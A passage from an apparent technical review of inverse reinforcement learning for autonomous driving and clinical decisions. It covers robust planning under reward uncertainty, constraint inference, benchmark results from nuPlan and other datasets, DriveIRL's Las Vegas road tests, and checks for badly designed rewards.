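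This kind of hedging can help in the braking example, where adversarial IRL fails. Suppose the prior gives reward A a probability of 0.1 and reward B 0.9. Dry-road data can't change these probabilities. On the wet road, late braking has an average return of −1.4 and slowing early has −2, so a planner that maximises the average brakes late. In the worst tenth of cases, the returns are −5 and −2, which favours slowing early. BROIL takes the transition model as given, so it needs the one for a wet road.

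Brown and colleagues tested the method on two small problems, drawing 2,000 rewards for each. In one, the task was to decide when to replace machine parts in a factory, where the cost of leaving them alone was usually low but occasionally very high. The policy with the best average return never replaced anything. The policy optimized for only the worst 1% of cases always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Giving up a little average return greatly improved the worst cases.

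The other problem was a grid with white and red cells and a single demonstration that stayed on white. One version of BROIL measured a policy's return directly and took a shortcut through a red cell, since white cells might carry penalties too. Another measured the return relative to the demonstrator's and avoided red cells at its most cautious setting. The second version seems better suited to driving and medicine, where the main worry is doing worse than current practice. Both versions beat maximum-entropy IRL and an older worst-case method. However, the researchers scored every method on the posterior that BROIL had optimised against, so the test doesn't show how BROIL performs when the posterior is wrong.

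The choice of policy depends heavily on the posterior. If the second reward in the table had a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the average over the worst tenth would be 4 for policy A and 2.9 for B, and A would score higher on both measures. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

The posterior is also expensive to compute, because the usual sampling methods solve a planning problem for each reward they try. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by learning a distribution over Q*, the return from each action followed by optimal behaviour. The reward then follows in one step:

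R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × average over s′ of [max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

They applied the method to a simulated highway, a lunar lander and two Atari games, in some cases learning directly from screen images. They note that earlier systems that applied IRL to real roads and maps generally learned a single reward. But their posterior is trained only on states that appear in the data, so they recommend adding recordings of other behaviour, such as the learner's own attempts, to cover states the demonstrators never visited.

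### Planning for the worst reward that fits

Lazzati and Metelli's method chooses the output whose largest possible loss, over every reward in the feasible set, is smallest. In planning, the output is a policy, and its loss under a given reward is how far its return falls short of the best possible. If A and B were the only policies available, the method would choose B, because B could lose at most 7 and A could lose 52. Because the method doesn't use probabilities, it would make the same choice if the second reward had a probability of one in a million.

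They implemented the idea for a narrower task, estimating how much better one policy is than another. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, works as follows:

1. Estimate from recordings how often each policy visits each state and takes each action.
2. Write each piece of feedback as a condition on the reward, such as "this driver is within 0.1 of optimal".
3. Find the largest and smallest differences in return that satisfy all the conditions.
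4. Report the midpoint, and half the gap between the two extremes as the greatest possible error.

With enough data, the algorithm provably comes as close as desired to the best worst-case answer, and the data it needs grows polynomially with the size of the problem. At least one reward must satisfy every condition by some margin, so the team has to allow each demonstrator to fall somewhat short of optimal.

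In a toy test, a simulated person named Alice valued three objects placed along a three-lane road. From six pieces of feedback, the algorithm estimated how much more she would like always steering right than always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. The algorithm calculated a range of −0.62 to 1.02, so it reported 0.2 with a maximum error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have given an error of 1.64. The range includes zero, so the feedback didn't show which policy Alice preferred.

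Worst-case planning can also be much too cautious. Brown and colleagues give the example of a car that never merges onto a busy highway. Crash penalties can cause this because crash-free driving records barely limit how large the penalty could be. Suppose an engineer allows penalties from 5 to 500, and a manoeuvre worth 1 unit has a 0.3% chance of a crash. A planner that maximises its worst return assumes a penalty of 500 and rejects the manoeuvre, because the expected penalty of 1.5 exceeds the gain of 1. A planner that minimises its worst loss relative to the best choice accepts it, because going ahead loses at most 0.5, if the penalty is 500, while refusing loses up to 0.985, if the penalty is 5. If the engineer raises the upper limit to 1,000, both planners reject the manoeuvre. The records give no reason to prefer either limit or either planner.

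None of this helps if the true reward is missing from the set. In the earlier example of passing a lorry on the hard shoulder, the features were progress and harshness, and neither feature accounted for a broken-down car around the bend, so hedging across every possible weighting of the two wouldn't help. A wrong behavioural model can also exclude the true reward. If an analyst mistakes a short-sighted demonstrator for a noisily rational one, the posterior can rule out the true reward after a single choice, and BROIL then plans for the worst of the wrong rewards that remain.

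### Learning what is forbidden

Good drivers and doctors follow rules as well as preferences. Constraint inference usually starts with a known reward and looks for places where the demonstrator passed up something attractive. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, derive the likelihood by adding one condition to the maximum-entropy problem, that a trajectory which enters a forbidden state has probability zero. For a set C of forbidden states, every allowed trajectory ξ then has probability

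P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)

where Z(C) adds up exp(R) over the allowed trajectories only.

Now forbid one more state, c, that no demonstration visits. Let p be the probability that the model previously gave to trajectories through c. Removing them leaves Z(C)(1 − p), so the log-likelihood of each demonstration rises by

−log(1 − p)

The more likely the model thought visits to c were, the more strongly their absence suggests that c is forbidden. At the starting weights in the lorry example, the model expects a tight-gap overtake 24% of the time and hard braking 9% of the time. If neither occurs in ten encounters, forbidding the overtake makes the records about 17 times more likely, compared with only about 2.6 times for forbidding hard braking.

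But the driver may never overtake because they dislike tight gaps. A larger penalty on harshness would also explain this behaviour, and as the penalty grows, its predictions approach those of a ban. Constraint inference can distinguish a penalty from a ban only because it assumes the reward is known, so an error in that reward can lead it to infer a ban that does not exist.

Forbidding an unvisited state never lowers the likelihood of the demonstrated trips, so the algorithm needs a rule for when to stop adding constraints. Shah and colleagues require a minimum gain per trip and cite a usual range of 0.01 to 2. With one kind of demonstrator, a threshold of 0.01 allows the algorithm to forbid an unvisited state if the model predicted that at least about 1% of trips would pass through it. A threshold of 2 raises that minimum to 86%. Because the gain is averaged over trips, a state predicted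 to appear in 5% of them is treated the same whether it is missing from ten trips or ten thousand.

Their method, multi-objective constraint inference, learns the reward as well and allows for several kinds of demonstrator who follow the same rules. It repeats three steps:

1. Estimate how likely each trip is to come from each kind of demonstrator.
2. Fit a maximum-entropy reward for each kind, giving more weight to the trips that probably belong to it.
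3. Test each unvisited state as a prohibition, add the one that raises the likelihood most, and continue until the gain falls below the threshold.

In the test, simulated walkers crossed a small grid while avoiding water. Some preferred grass and others preferred rocks. The method identified the water but also marked as forbidden some ordinary squares that no walker had visited. On a five-by-five grid, its mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. When the researchers repeated the test with 50 random sets of demonstrations, the error was 0.023 with two kinds of walker and 0.027 with only one, so allowing for different preferences explains little of the improvement. About 13% of the squares the method marked as forbidden were allowed.

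A falsely inferred prohibition can be dangerous. Drivers rarely use the hard shoulder, so the method might treat it as forbidden, and the car then wouldn't steer onto it to avoid a collision. In a hospital, the method might forbid a useful dose because the pharmacy had never stocked it. Shah and colleagues suggest applying their method to cancer care, where patients share toxicity limits but differ in how much they would endure to live longer. Researchers have already inferred constraints from sepsis records. Developers can write known prohibitions by hand instead of inferring them, as they did in DriveIRL's safety filter.

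### Why a known limit still hides preferences

Even with an explicit limit, it may not be possible to learn the reward as before. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a demonstrator who maximises a reward while keeping some average cost below a known limit. They proved that this demonstrator behaves exactly like one who has no limit but whose reward is reduced by a fixed amount for each unit of the cost. That amount depends on the environment and the limit.

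Suppose a strong dose is worth 2 units more than a weak one but causes dangerously low blood pressure in 20% of patients, while the weak dose never does. Hospital rules limit this to 10% of patients overall. A maximum-entropy doctor would give the strong dose 88% of the time without the rule and 50% of the time with it. Standard IRL, which does not model the rule, would fit the 50% rate by inferring a penalty of 10 for each case of low blood pressure. If the hospital then lowered the limit to 5%, a policy using that penalty would still cause low blood pressure in 10% of patients. Meeting the new limit would require a penalty of about 15.5.

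Telling the algorithm about the rule solves this problem, but the algorithm still can't tell exactly how much the doctor values the strong dose. A doctor who valued it at 5 units would also stop at 50%, because the rule allows no more. Similarly, a driver who always travels at the speed limit doesn't reveal how fast they would like to go. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with safety constraints, a maximum-entropy demonstrator's behaviour generally no longer determines the reward up to potential shaping. To work under new limits and new transition models, a reward must match the true one up to a constant.

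### Choosing which demonstrations to collect

Better data can remove wrong rewards from the set, leaving planners less to hedge against. Villin and colleagues first take the available environments in turn, then ask for demonstrations in the one where they expect to learn most. They choose it by calculating how sensitive each environment's best policy is to the parts of the reward that remain uncertain.

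They prove that, after the first phase, the largest loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. The proof doesn't cover a version that skips the first phase, but in a test with 100 simulated mazes, that version did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It also did best on environments outside the training set. When the training environments differed unevenly, its largest loss on new environments was 0.13, compared with 0.20 for taking the training environments in turn.

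Varied data also helps methods that don't learn a reward. A single policy that imitated demonstrators from many training environments had a largest loss of 0.05 when the environments differed by similar amounts, close to the 0.03 for a learned reward. When the differences were uneven, its loss rose to 0.24. Learning a reward therefore still had an advantage, but some of the benefit usually credited to IRL comes from the variety of the demonstrations.

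The calculations require a transition model for every environment, and the algorithm has to find an optimal policy in each one it uses, which takes a lot of computing. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the algorithm cannot recover a missing feature by choosing better questions.

Choosing the starting point is sometimes easier than changing the environment. Bajgar and colleagues use their posterior to pick the state from which the next demonstration should begin. For a clinician, that state could be a written description of a patient. Villin and colleagues also describe a version that picks all the environments in advance, which would suit a study that needs approval before it starts.

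### Using demonstrators who fall short

A hospital may have records from many doctors, none of whom is best at everything. Kim and colleagues keep only the rewards under which each demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour by no more than a given limit. Adding a demonstrator can therefore shrink this set but never enlarge it. If the limits are correct and the demonstrators together cover enough situations, the remaining rewards can identify the best behaviour even though nobody demonstrated it.

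Suppose one driver uses shortcut X but never Y, another uses Y but never X, and each is within 0.1 of optimal. The value of each shortcut must then lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so the records don't determine whether the shortcuts are good or bad. The answer depends on the poor baseline policy from which the method is designed to separate the demonstrators. If the baseline uses neither shortcut, the method sets both values to 0.1 and recommends both shortcuts. If the baseline uses both, the method sets both values to −0.1 and recommends neither. If a team mistook good practice for bad when choosing the baseline, the method would therefore recommend the opposite of good practice.

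In the earlier grid test where each added demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last, this method's error fell from 0.428 to 0.002, with the same declared limit of 0.1 for every demonstrator. For real doctors or drivers, a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, while one that is too loose leaves the set almost as large as before. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data, though that performance is hard to measure on a hospital ward.

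### What researchers may ask of drivers and clinicians

Researchers can reasonably record ordinary driving on public roads in different weather, vehicles and towns, provided they protect people's privacy. They should not send a driver onto an icy public road to find out which of two reward functions is right, because other road users haven't agreed to the risk. They should run such tests in a simulator, and can use trained volunteers on a closed track to test some of the conditions the simulator gets wrong.

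The active-learning algorithm often chose unsolvable mazes, which correspond to a junction with no safe way out or a patient whom no treatment can help. Such situations may be the most informative, but researchers can present them only in a simulator or on paper and must not create them in reality.

In healthcare, researchers can ask clinicians what they would do for a simulated patient, or compare existing records from different hospitals with ethical approval and proper data protection. Changing a real patient's treatment to learn about a doctor's preferences is not acceptable, because the patient bears the risk and gains nothing. Researchers can assign treatments at random in an approved trial if patients consent and doctors are unsure which treatment is better, but the trial's purpose must be to compare the treatments.

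The same reasoning applies to imperfect demonstrators. It is reasonable to use supervised trainees' past decisions or to ask a volunteer to drive badly in a simulator, but it is never acceptable to ask a doctor to give worse care so that an algorithm has poor decisions to compare with good ones.

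## Studies of recorded traffic

Unlike the simulations, recordings of real traffic capture drivers whose goals and mistakes no researcher programmed. A typical study fits a reward to part of a recording and tests it on the rest. Because the drivers' true rewards are unknown, the test can measure only how closely the model reproduces their paths, or how well a planner drives in a simulation built from the recording.

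### Fitting a reward to highway driving

*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) uses NGSIM, a public dataset that gives vehicles' positions ten times a second. The recording it uses covers nearly 3,000 vehicles on 640 metres of US Highway 101 between 7:50 and 8:05 one morning.

The maximum-entropy formula divides by a sum over every available trajectory, and a car has infinitely many. Huang and colleagues replaced them with a small sample:

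1. Take five seconds of a recorded drive and note the car's starting position and speed.
2. Generate about 30 smooth candidate paths. Each stays in the lane or moves to a neighbouring one, and ends at a speed within 5 metres per second of the starting speed.
3. Simulate each candidate among the recorded neighbours and add up its features.
4. Adjust the weights until the model's average features match the driver's.

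The features were speed, forward and sideways acceleration, jerk (how fast the acceleration changes), closeness to the cars ahead and behind, collisions, and the braking that a manoeuvre forces on other drivers. Closeness to the car ahead is e⁻ʰ, where h is the gap in seconds, so a two-second gap scores 0.14 and a one-second gap 0.37. The researchers fixed the collision weight at −10 instead of learning it, because the fixed weight predicted the driving better. The records contained no crashes, so they could not have determined the weight anyway.

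The error is the distance, after five seconds, between the car's real position and the nearest of the model's three most probable candidates. The averages below cover 100 vehicles in scenes held back from training.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Reward with separate weights for each driver | 2.07 m |
| Reward with one set of weights for all drivers | 2.68 m |
| Hand-written rules for following and changing lanes | 4.50 m |
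| Constant velocity | 4.99 m |

The reward models were allowed three predictions for each path and the other two models only one, which exaggerates the difference. The advantage of separate weights is also doubtful. Each driver spent 50 to 70 seconds on this stretch, and the researchers cut that drive into 50 five-second segments. The segments must overlap heavily, so a randomly chosen test segment shares most of its seconds with training segments from the same drive. The shared weights were trained on only 20 vehicles, so their training data had no such overlap with the test segments for most of the 100 drivers.

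Huang and colleagues also ran a test in which the neighbouring cars kept to their recorded paths whatever the candidate did. The per-driver model then fitted the training data slightly better but did worse on the test scenes, with an error of 2.15 metres, and the error with shared weights rose to 3.17 metres. They suggest that this makes some lane changes look like crashes when a real driver would have made room. In another test, they replaced the neighbours' recorded futures with forecasts, which are all a real car would have. The per-driver error rose to 2.32 metres, while the error with shared weights barely changed.

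### Roundabouts and unfamiliar roads

*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) studied roundabouts in the public INTERACTION dataset, using 113 drives without interaction and 233 pairs in which one car tried to merge while another was already on the roundabout. Such datasets are small, and an earlier study of highway merging, *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), used 80 drives for training and 54 for testing.

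Their sampler finds collision-free paths, smooths them so that a car could follow them, and adds speed profiles for both giving way and going first. It then evens out the sample so that each region of the feature space has roughly the same number of candidates. Without this step, uneven sampling would distort the probabilities. If two manoeuvres were equally good but the sample contained 90 versions of one and ten of the other, the model would assign the first a 90% probability.

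The researchers compared this with three other versions of maximum-entropy IRL. The table gives the average distance from the real path in metres.

| Method | Solo, same roundabout | Solo, new road | Interacting, same roundabout | Interacting, new road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled candidates | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 |
| Only the best path under the current reward | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
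| Approximation around the recorded path | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Neural-network reward and policy | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 |

The rewards with hand-chosen features still worked on new roads, though the solo error more than tripled. The neural network failed badly, but Wu and colleagues note that it had too little data to train well. These errors look far smaller than the highway ones partly because every candidate starts and ends where the recorded drive did.

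The learned weights are less reassuring than the predictions. The weight on jerk, relative to a weight of 1 on forward acceleration, was 0.363 for solo drivers and 0.007 for interacting ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that drivers pay less attention to jerk when they interact, but it seems at least as likely that the data barely determine this weight, since jerk and acceleration tend to rise together. The researchers also rescaled each feature by its largest value in the dataset, which makes weights from different datasets hard to compare.

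### Letting the planner drive

A planner can match recorded paths closely and still drive badly. In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) learned 12 reward weights from drives in a Volkswagen prototype, using scenes without moving traffic. Learning started from an expert's hand-tuned weights and brought the planner's paths 22% closer to the human's on straight roads and 4% closer on curves. However, the researchers put the car back on the human's path after every planning cycle.

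This is an *open-loop test*, which works as follows:

1. Show the planner one moment of a recorded drive.
2. Compare its proposed path with the one the human took.
3. Move on to the next recorded moment, wherever the planner wanted to go.

In a *closed-loop test*, the planner has to live with its own decisions:

1. Place a simulated car in the recorded scene.
2. Let the planner propose a path, and move the car a fraction of a second along it.
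3. Give the planner the scene from the car's new position, and repeat until the scenario ends.
4. Score the whole drive for collisions, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules.

*NuPlan* (2021), the proposal for what became a widely used closed-loop benchmark, gives accumulating drift as one reason that open-loop testing is not enough. Suppose a planner drifts five centimetres to the left every half second. An open-loop test starts the car from the human's path each time, so its half-second error is always five centimetres. In a 15-second closed-loop test, the 30 drifts add up to 1.5 metres, enough to put the car over the line in an ordinary highway lane. The drift would probably also grow, as a cloned driver's errors do once the car leaves its training data.

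### How the two tests rank planners

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023) reports both tests on 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, which draws on 1,300 hours of real driving. All scores run from 0 to 100, and a collision that is the planner's fault usually reduces a scenario's closed-loop score to zero. The other cars either replay their recorded movements or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead.

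| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules and learning | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human path | | 100 | 94 | 80 |

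The two tests rank the planners in nearly opposite orders. PDM-Open has the best open-loop score. Its only inputs are its own recent motion and the centre line of its route, yet it predicts human paths better than planners that use data on other cars. However, it drives worse than a formula published in 2000. None of these planners uses a reward inferred by IRL, but the result applies to IRL studies too, because the highway and roundabout errors above are also distances from a recorded path.

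PDM-Hybrid shows that designers can easily raise a planner's benchmark score without improving its driving. It takes the first two seconds of its proposed path from PDM-Closed and uses a neural network to correct the rest. The simulator's controller uses only those two seconds, so the car drives exactly as it does with PDM-Closed. The open-loop score covers eight seconds, and it doubles from 42 to 84. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which averaged the three scores. Dauner and colleagues said openly that the driving had not improved, and they advised against using open-loop scores as the main measure of planning.

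PDM-Closed has a high closed-loop score, but it optimises something close to what the benchmark measures. It simulates 15 candidate paths and picks the best with a hand-written scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's own metric.

The benchmark's designers reported the same split between learned and rule-based planners in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024). They acknowledged that simulating traffic with IDM may unfairly favor an IDM planner. *nuPlan-R* (2025) describes a revised benchmark in which the other cars react more realistically. On this benchmark, the rule-based planners lost their advantage and the learned ones improved.

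Learned planners' scores on the original benchmark have also risen. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) reports that Flow Planner, a learned planner from 2025, scores 90.4 with replayed traffic, close to PDM-Closed's 92.8. The gap is wider with IDM traffic, which follows the rules that PDM-Closed was built on. There Flow Planner scores 83.3 and PDM-Closed 92.1.

### Limits of replayed traffic

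Replayed cars cannot react to the planner, so if it brakes earlier than the human did, the car behind may drive into it. If it goes faster than the human did, objects can appear suddenly in front of it. Cars simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) do react, but they yield too readily and keep strictly to the centre line. The simulator also gives every planner a detailed map and the exact positions of the other cars, which no real car has.

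Both tests use the human's path as the standard to some extent. The open-loop test does so directly, so a planner that safely picks a different lane from the human can score zero for the scenario. The closed-loop test measures the planner's progress relative to the human's. The recorded human path scores only 80 in IDM traffic, 12 points below PDM-Closed, but this is weak evidence that PDM-Closed drives better than people, because the simulator has replaced the traffic the human was responding to.

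Ordinary recordings contain few dangerous moments, so a planner's average score on them mostly reflects easy driving. Researchers have therefore assembled a harder set of nuPlan scenarios. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), the imitation planner PlanTF scores 84 on the standard scenarios with replayed traffic and 70 on the hard ones, while the recorded human path's score falls only from 94 to 86.

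### A planner with two rewards

The high scores above come mostly from imitation or hand-written rules. But TreeIRL, a recent planner from the driving company Motional, uses both a reward inferred from demonstrations and one written by engineers. A tree search explores sequences of speed changes and keeps 100 promising ones, using the engineers' reward to score comfort, speed, clearance and collisions. A neural network then picks the most human-like of the 100. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025, *TreeIRL*) trained this network by maximum-entropy IRL on 1,360 hours of expert driving.

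For each training scene, they labelled the candidate nearest the human's path as correct, excluding any that would have hit the recorded traffic. They gave less weight to differences further in the future, since a driver may be reacting to something no planner could have foreseen, such as a light about to turn green.

Several planners were tested in closed loop on 7,051 nuPlan scenarios with replayed traffic, including 134 in which another car cut in abruptly at close range. DriveIRL, an earlier planner by Phan-Minh and colleagues, has a similar learned scorer but takes its candidates from a simpler generator.

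| Planner | Source of the reward | Collisions, all scenarios | Collisions, hard cut-ins | Comfortable drives, hard cut-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search alone | Engineers | 1% | 31% | 84% |
| DriveIRL | Demonstrations | 1% | 34% | 86% |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | Demonstrations, plus hand-written filter | 1% | 16% | 75% |
| TreeIRL | Both | 1% | 19% | 87% |

The four planners look equally safe across all scenarios because hard cut-ins make up less than 2% of them. In the cut-ins, the learned reward alone did no better than the engineers' reward alone, but combining them removed over a third of the collisions. TreeIRL and the filtered DriveIRL differ by about four collisions, too few to say which is safer. These results support using a learned reward to choose among options that another component has already screened, but not relying on it alone to reject dangerous ones.

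Other recent work trains planners further by reinforcement learning on a specified reward, but a planner can score higher on its reward while driving worse. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), which adapts released driving models to real vehicles, tested a reward that scored the planner's proposed path without letting the car follow it. The resulting planner succeeded in 78.1% of closed-loop tests, compared with 82.2% for the released model, because the car repeated an offset in the path every time it replanned. Scoring what happened when the simulated car followed the path raised the success rate to 94.4%, and adding a term that kept the motion close to human driving raised it to 95.2%.

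### Does the reward prefer a crash to standing still?

Researchers can find some faults in a reward without training or testing a planner. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight sanity checks and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. Engineers had written all the rewards in these papers by hand.

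The simplest check compares a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the crash a higher score.

To see how this happens, suppose a reward gives 10 points per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and subtracts 40 for a crash. The parked car gets 0 and the crashed car gets 50 − 40 = 10. Raising the penalty to 100 puts the two in the right order, but the reward may still tolerate far too much risk. A further check finds the probability p of a successful trip at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

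G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a trip. Here 0 = 100p − 50(1 − p), so p is one third. The reward favours driving as long as fewer than two trips in three end in a crash, or one crash every 10 kilometres. In this example the break-even distance is simply the penalty divided by the points per kilometre, so demanding 100,000 kilometres between crashes would take a penalty of a million.

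Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, based on Knox and colleagues' rough estimate of that driver's crash rate. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game.

A huge penalty could teach a learning car never to move. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, a planner that did not imitate local driving before reinforcement learning had a stall rate of 14.1%. To prevent stalling, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy or gradually raising the penalty to its proper value during training.

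The other checks look for:

- rewards for a style of driving instead of its results, which appeared in at least 13 of the 19 papers (a penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian);
- loopholes, such as driving in circles to collect points for progress;
- outcomes that the reward leaves out;
- outcomes that it counts twice;
- tuning by trial and error, which all eight teams that described their process had done;
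- incomplete descriptions of the reward and the task, which affected nine of the ten papers examined in detail.

Knox and colleagues recommend the same checks for learned rewards. The roundabout reward for solo drivers would fail one of them. Its only features are speed, acceleration and jerk, so driving through a parked car scores the same as driving past it at the same speed. This does no harm while the sampler removes colliding paths, but the reward would be dangerous in a planner without that sampler. The highway reward does include collisions and gives each one −10. If a planner used it to weigh risks, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash would lower the expected reward by 0.01, the same as a change of 0.01 in a feature with a weight of 1.

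Engineers could give TreeIRL's learned scorer two candidates in the same scene, one that stops and one that crashes, and see which scores higher. They could not use the scorer to work out an acceptable number of kilometres per crash, because its training compares candidates only within a scene. As in the lorry example, adding a constant to every score in a scene changes no probability, so the totals for whole trips have no fixed meaning.

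## Road tests and the safety record of deployed vehicles

On a public road, a planner must handle sensor errors, braking delays and other drivers who react to its actions. Few teams have published results from using a learned reward to drive a real car under these conditions. The best-documented case is DriveIRL, which Motional tested on the Las Vegas Strip in 2022. Driverless taxis have since covered hundreds of millions of miles, but their operators disclose much less about how their planners work.

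### From recorded driving to a planner

Phan-Minh and colleagues recorded a skilled driver in central Las Vegas and cut the recordings into 182,032 scenarios of 11 seconds each, about 556 hours in all. They mainly wanted DriveIRL to learn how to follow other cars, so they removed every scenario in which the driver changed lanes. In 29% of the remaining scenarios, the car never moved.

DriveIRL plans in three steps:

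1. Generate 50 to 150 candidate paths along the route. Each has a constant acceleration, from hard braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s², and leads back to the centre of the lane.
2. Discard the candidates that fail a hand-written safety filter.
3. Score the rest with a neural network trained by maximum-entropy IRL, and send the best one to the car's controller.

The network has about 88,700 parameters, but engineers chose its inputs: the time to a collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, jerk, sideways acceleration, continuity with the car's recent motion, and the speed limit. The first two require a forecast of what other road users will do, and that forecast also comes from hand-written formulas.

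The filter checks whether the car could follow a candidate for one second and then brake at 2.5 m/s² without coming within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead. It assumes the other vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s². If both are travelling at 10 m/s, the vehicle ahead would stop in about 14 metres. The car would need about 34 metres, because the filter also makes it build up its braking gradually. A candidate that keeps the car's speed constant for the first second therefore passes only if the gap is at least about 21 metres.

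This leaves some braking capacity in reserve. If the vehicle ahead braked at 7 m/s² instead, braking at 2.5 m/s² would not prevent a collision, but braking at 5 m/s² would stop the car with several metres to spare. The filter accounts only for what is in front of the car, so it can't prevent a collision from the side.

### What the hand-written parts contributed

The researchers removed one part at a time to see what each contributed, and ran 1,000 closed-loop scenarios with replayed traffic. They counted only collisions with vehicles in front, since replayed cars can't react.

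| Version of DriveIRL | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Complete scorer | 0.001 |
| No time-to-collision input | 0.055 |
| No information about the vehicle ahead | 0.004 |
| Unsafe candidates kept when choosing the training example | 0.036 |

A rate of 0.001 is about one collision in the whole test, so the difference between 0.001 and 0.004 could be chance. The other two differences are too large to be chance. Without the time-to-collision input, the network still received the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead and was trained on the same human driving, but it crashed about 55 times as often.

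The learned reward in the last row reflects hand-written safety rules, even with the safety filter off on the road. As with TreeIRL, training treats the candidate nearest the human's path as the demonstration. That candidate may be unsafe even if the human drove safely, for example because it brakes slightly later. The engineers normally used the rules to remove possibly unsafe candidates before picking the nearest one. When they skipped this step, the network learned to prefer some paths that no careful driver would have taken.

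A second test compared DriveIRL with simpler planners on 3,000 new scenarios. The last column adds a penalty when the vehicle points in a different direction from the human driver's.

| Planner | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Difference from the human's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with filter | 0.001 | 0.006 | 2.2 |
| DriveIRL without filter | 0.003 | 0.017 | 2.4 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.005 | 0.019 | 4.5 |
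| Constant speed | 0.161 | 0.166 | 4.0 |

The Intelligent Driver Model, which involves no learning, avoided nearly all the collisions that a car at constant speed would have had. It had 15 collisions and the unfiltered DriveIRL had about nine, which is weak evidence of an improvement. The clearer benefit of the learned reward was that the car drove much more like the human. The filter's clearest effect in this test was to cut tailgating by nearly two thirds.

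### Fifteen miles on the Strip

The team tested DriveIRL in a simulation of the route and on private courses before driving it on public roads. On the Las Vegas Strip, a trained operator sat ready to take over, and had to at construction zones, at bus stops, and when the car needed to yield to an emergency vehicle.

Without the safety filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the operator overrode it twice for undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and every takeover was mandatory. The autonomous share was about 80% both times, but it depended more on how much of the route required a takeover than on the planner.

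The drives were too short to show that the filter reduced overrides. If the filter made no difference and the two overrides occurred at random over the 15.7 autonomous miles, both would occur in the unfiltered part 31% of the time.

In video clips from the tests, DriveIRL handled one sharp cut-in at about 10 metres per second but failed to handle another, and the operator had to take over. In a third clip, it braked hard behind a vehicle, and the operator stepped in near the end to keep a comfortable distance. It also changed lanes smoothly, although its training data contained no lane changes. This ability presumably came from the route and the hand-written path generator.

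These tests show that a learned reward can be used to choose speeds and gaps in dense traffic on a real car, with other components limiting the choices and a person ready to intervene. This was new in 2022, but the tests don't show how often the system would cause a crash without those safeguards.

### The Volkswagen prototype

Rosbach and colleagues also mention real-world tests, but the results they report come from human drives recorded on a test track and replayed through the planner of their Volkswagen prototype. In these results, the learned reward therefore did not determine where the car went.

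The researchers' comparison with an expert's hand-tuned reward is also less fair than it looks. The expert tuned one reward for driving in general, while the algorithm learned separate rewards for straight roads and curves. The researchers scored both by how closely the planner's paths matched a human's, which the algorithm had learned to imitate. Learning could still replace much of the tedious tuning. Starting from random weights, it brought the planner's paths 73% closer to the human's on straight roads and 43% closer on curves.

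The planner also had constraints that no reward could override. Rosbach and colleagues argue that the reward therefore affects driving style without compromising safety. DriveIRL separates safety from driving style in the same way. This design is sensible, but it means that neither study tests whether a learned reward is safe by itself.

### How many miles would be enough?

Suppose a car causes some kind of event at a constant rate of λ per mile, with each event independent of the others. The probability of seeing none in n miles is

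P(no events) = e^(−λn)

The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that gives such a record a 5% probability. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

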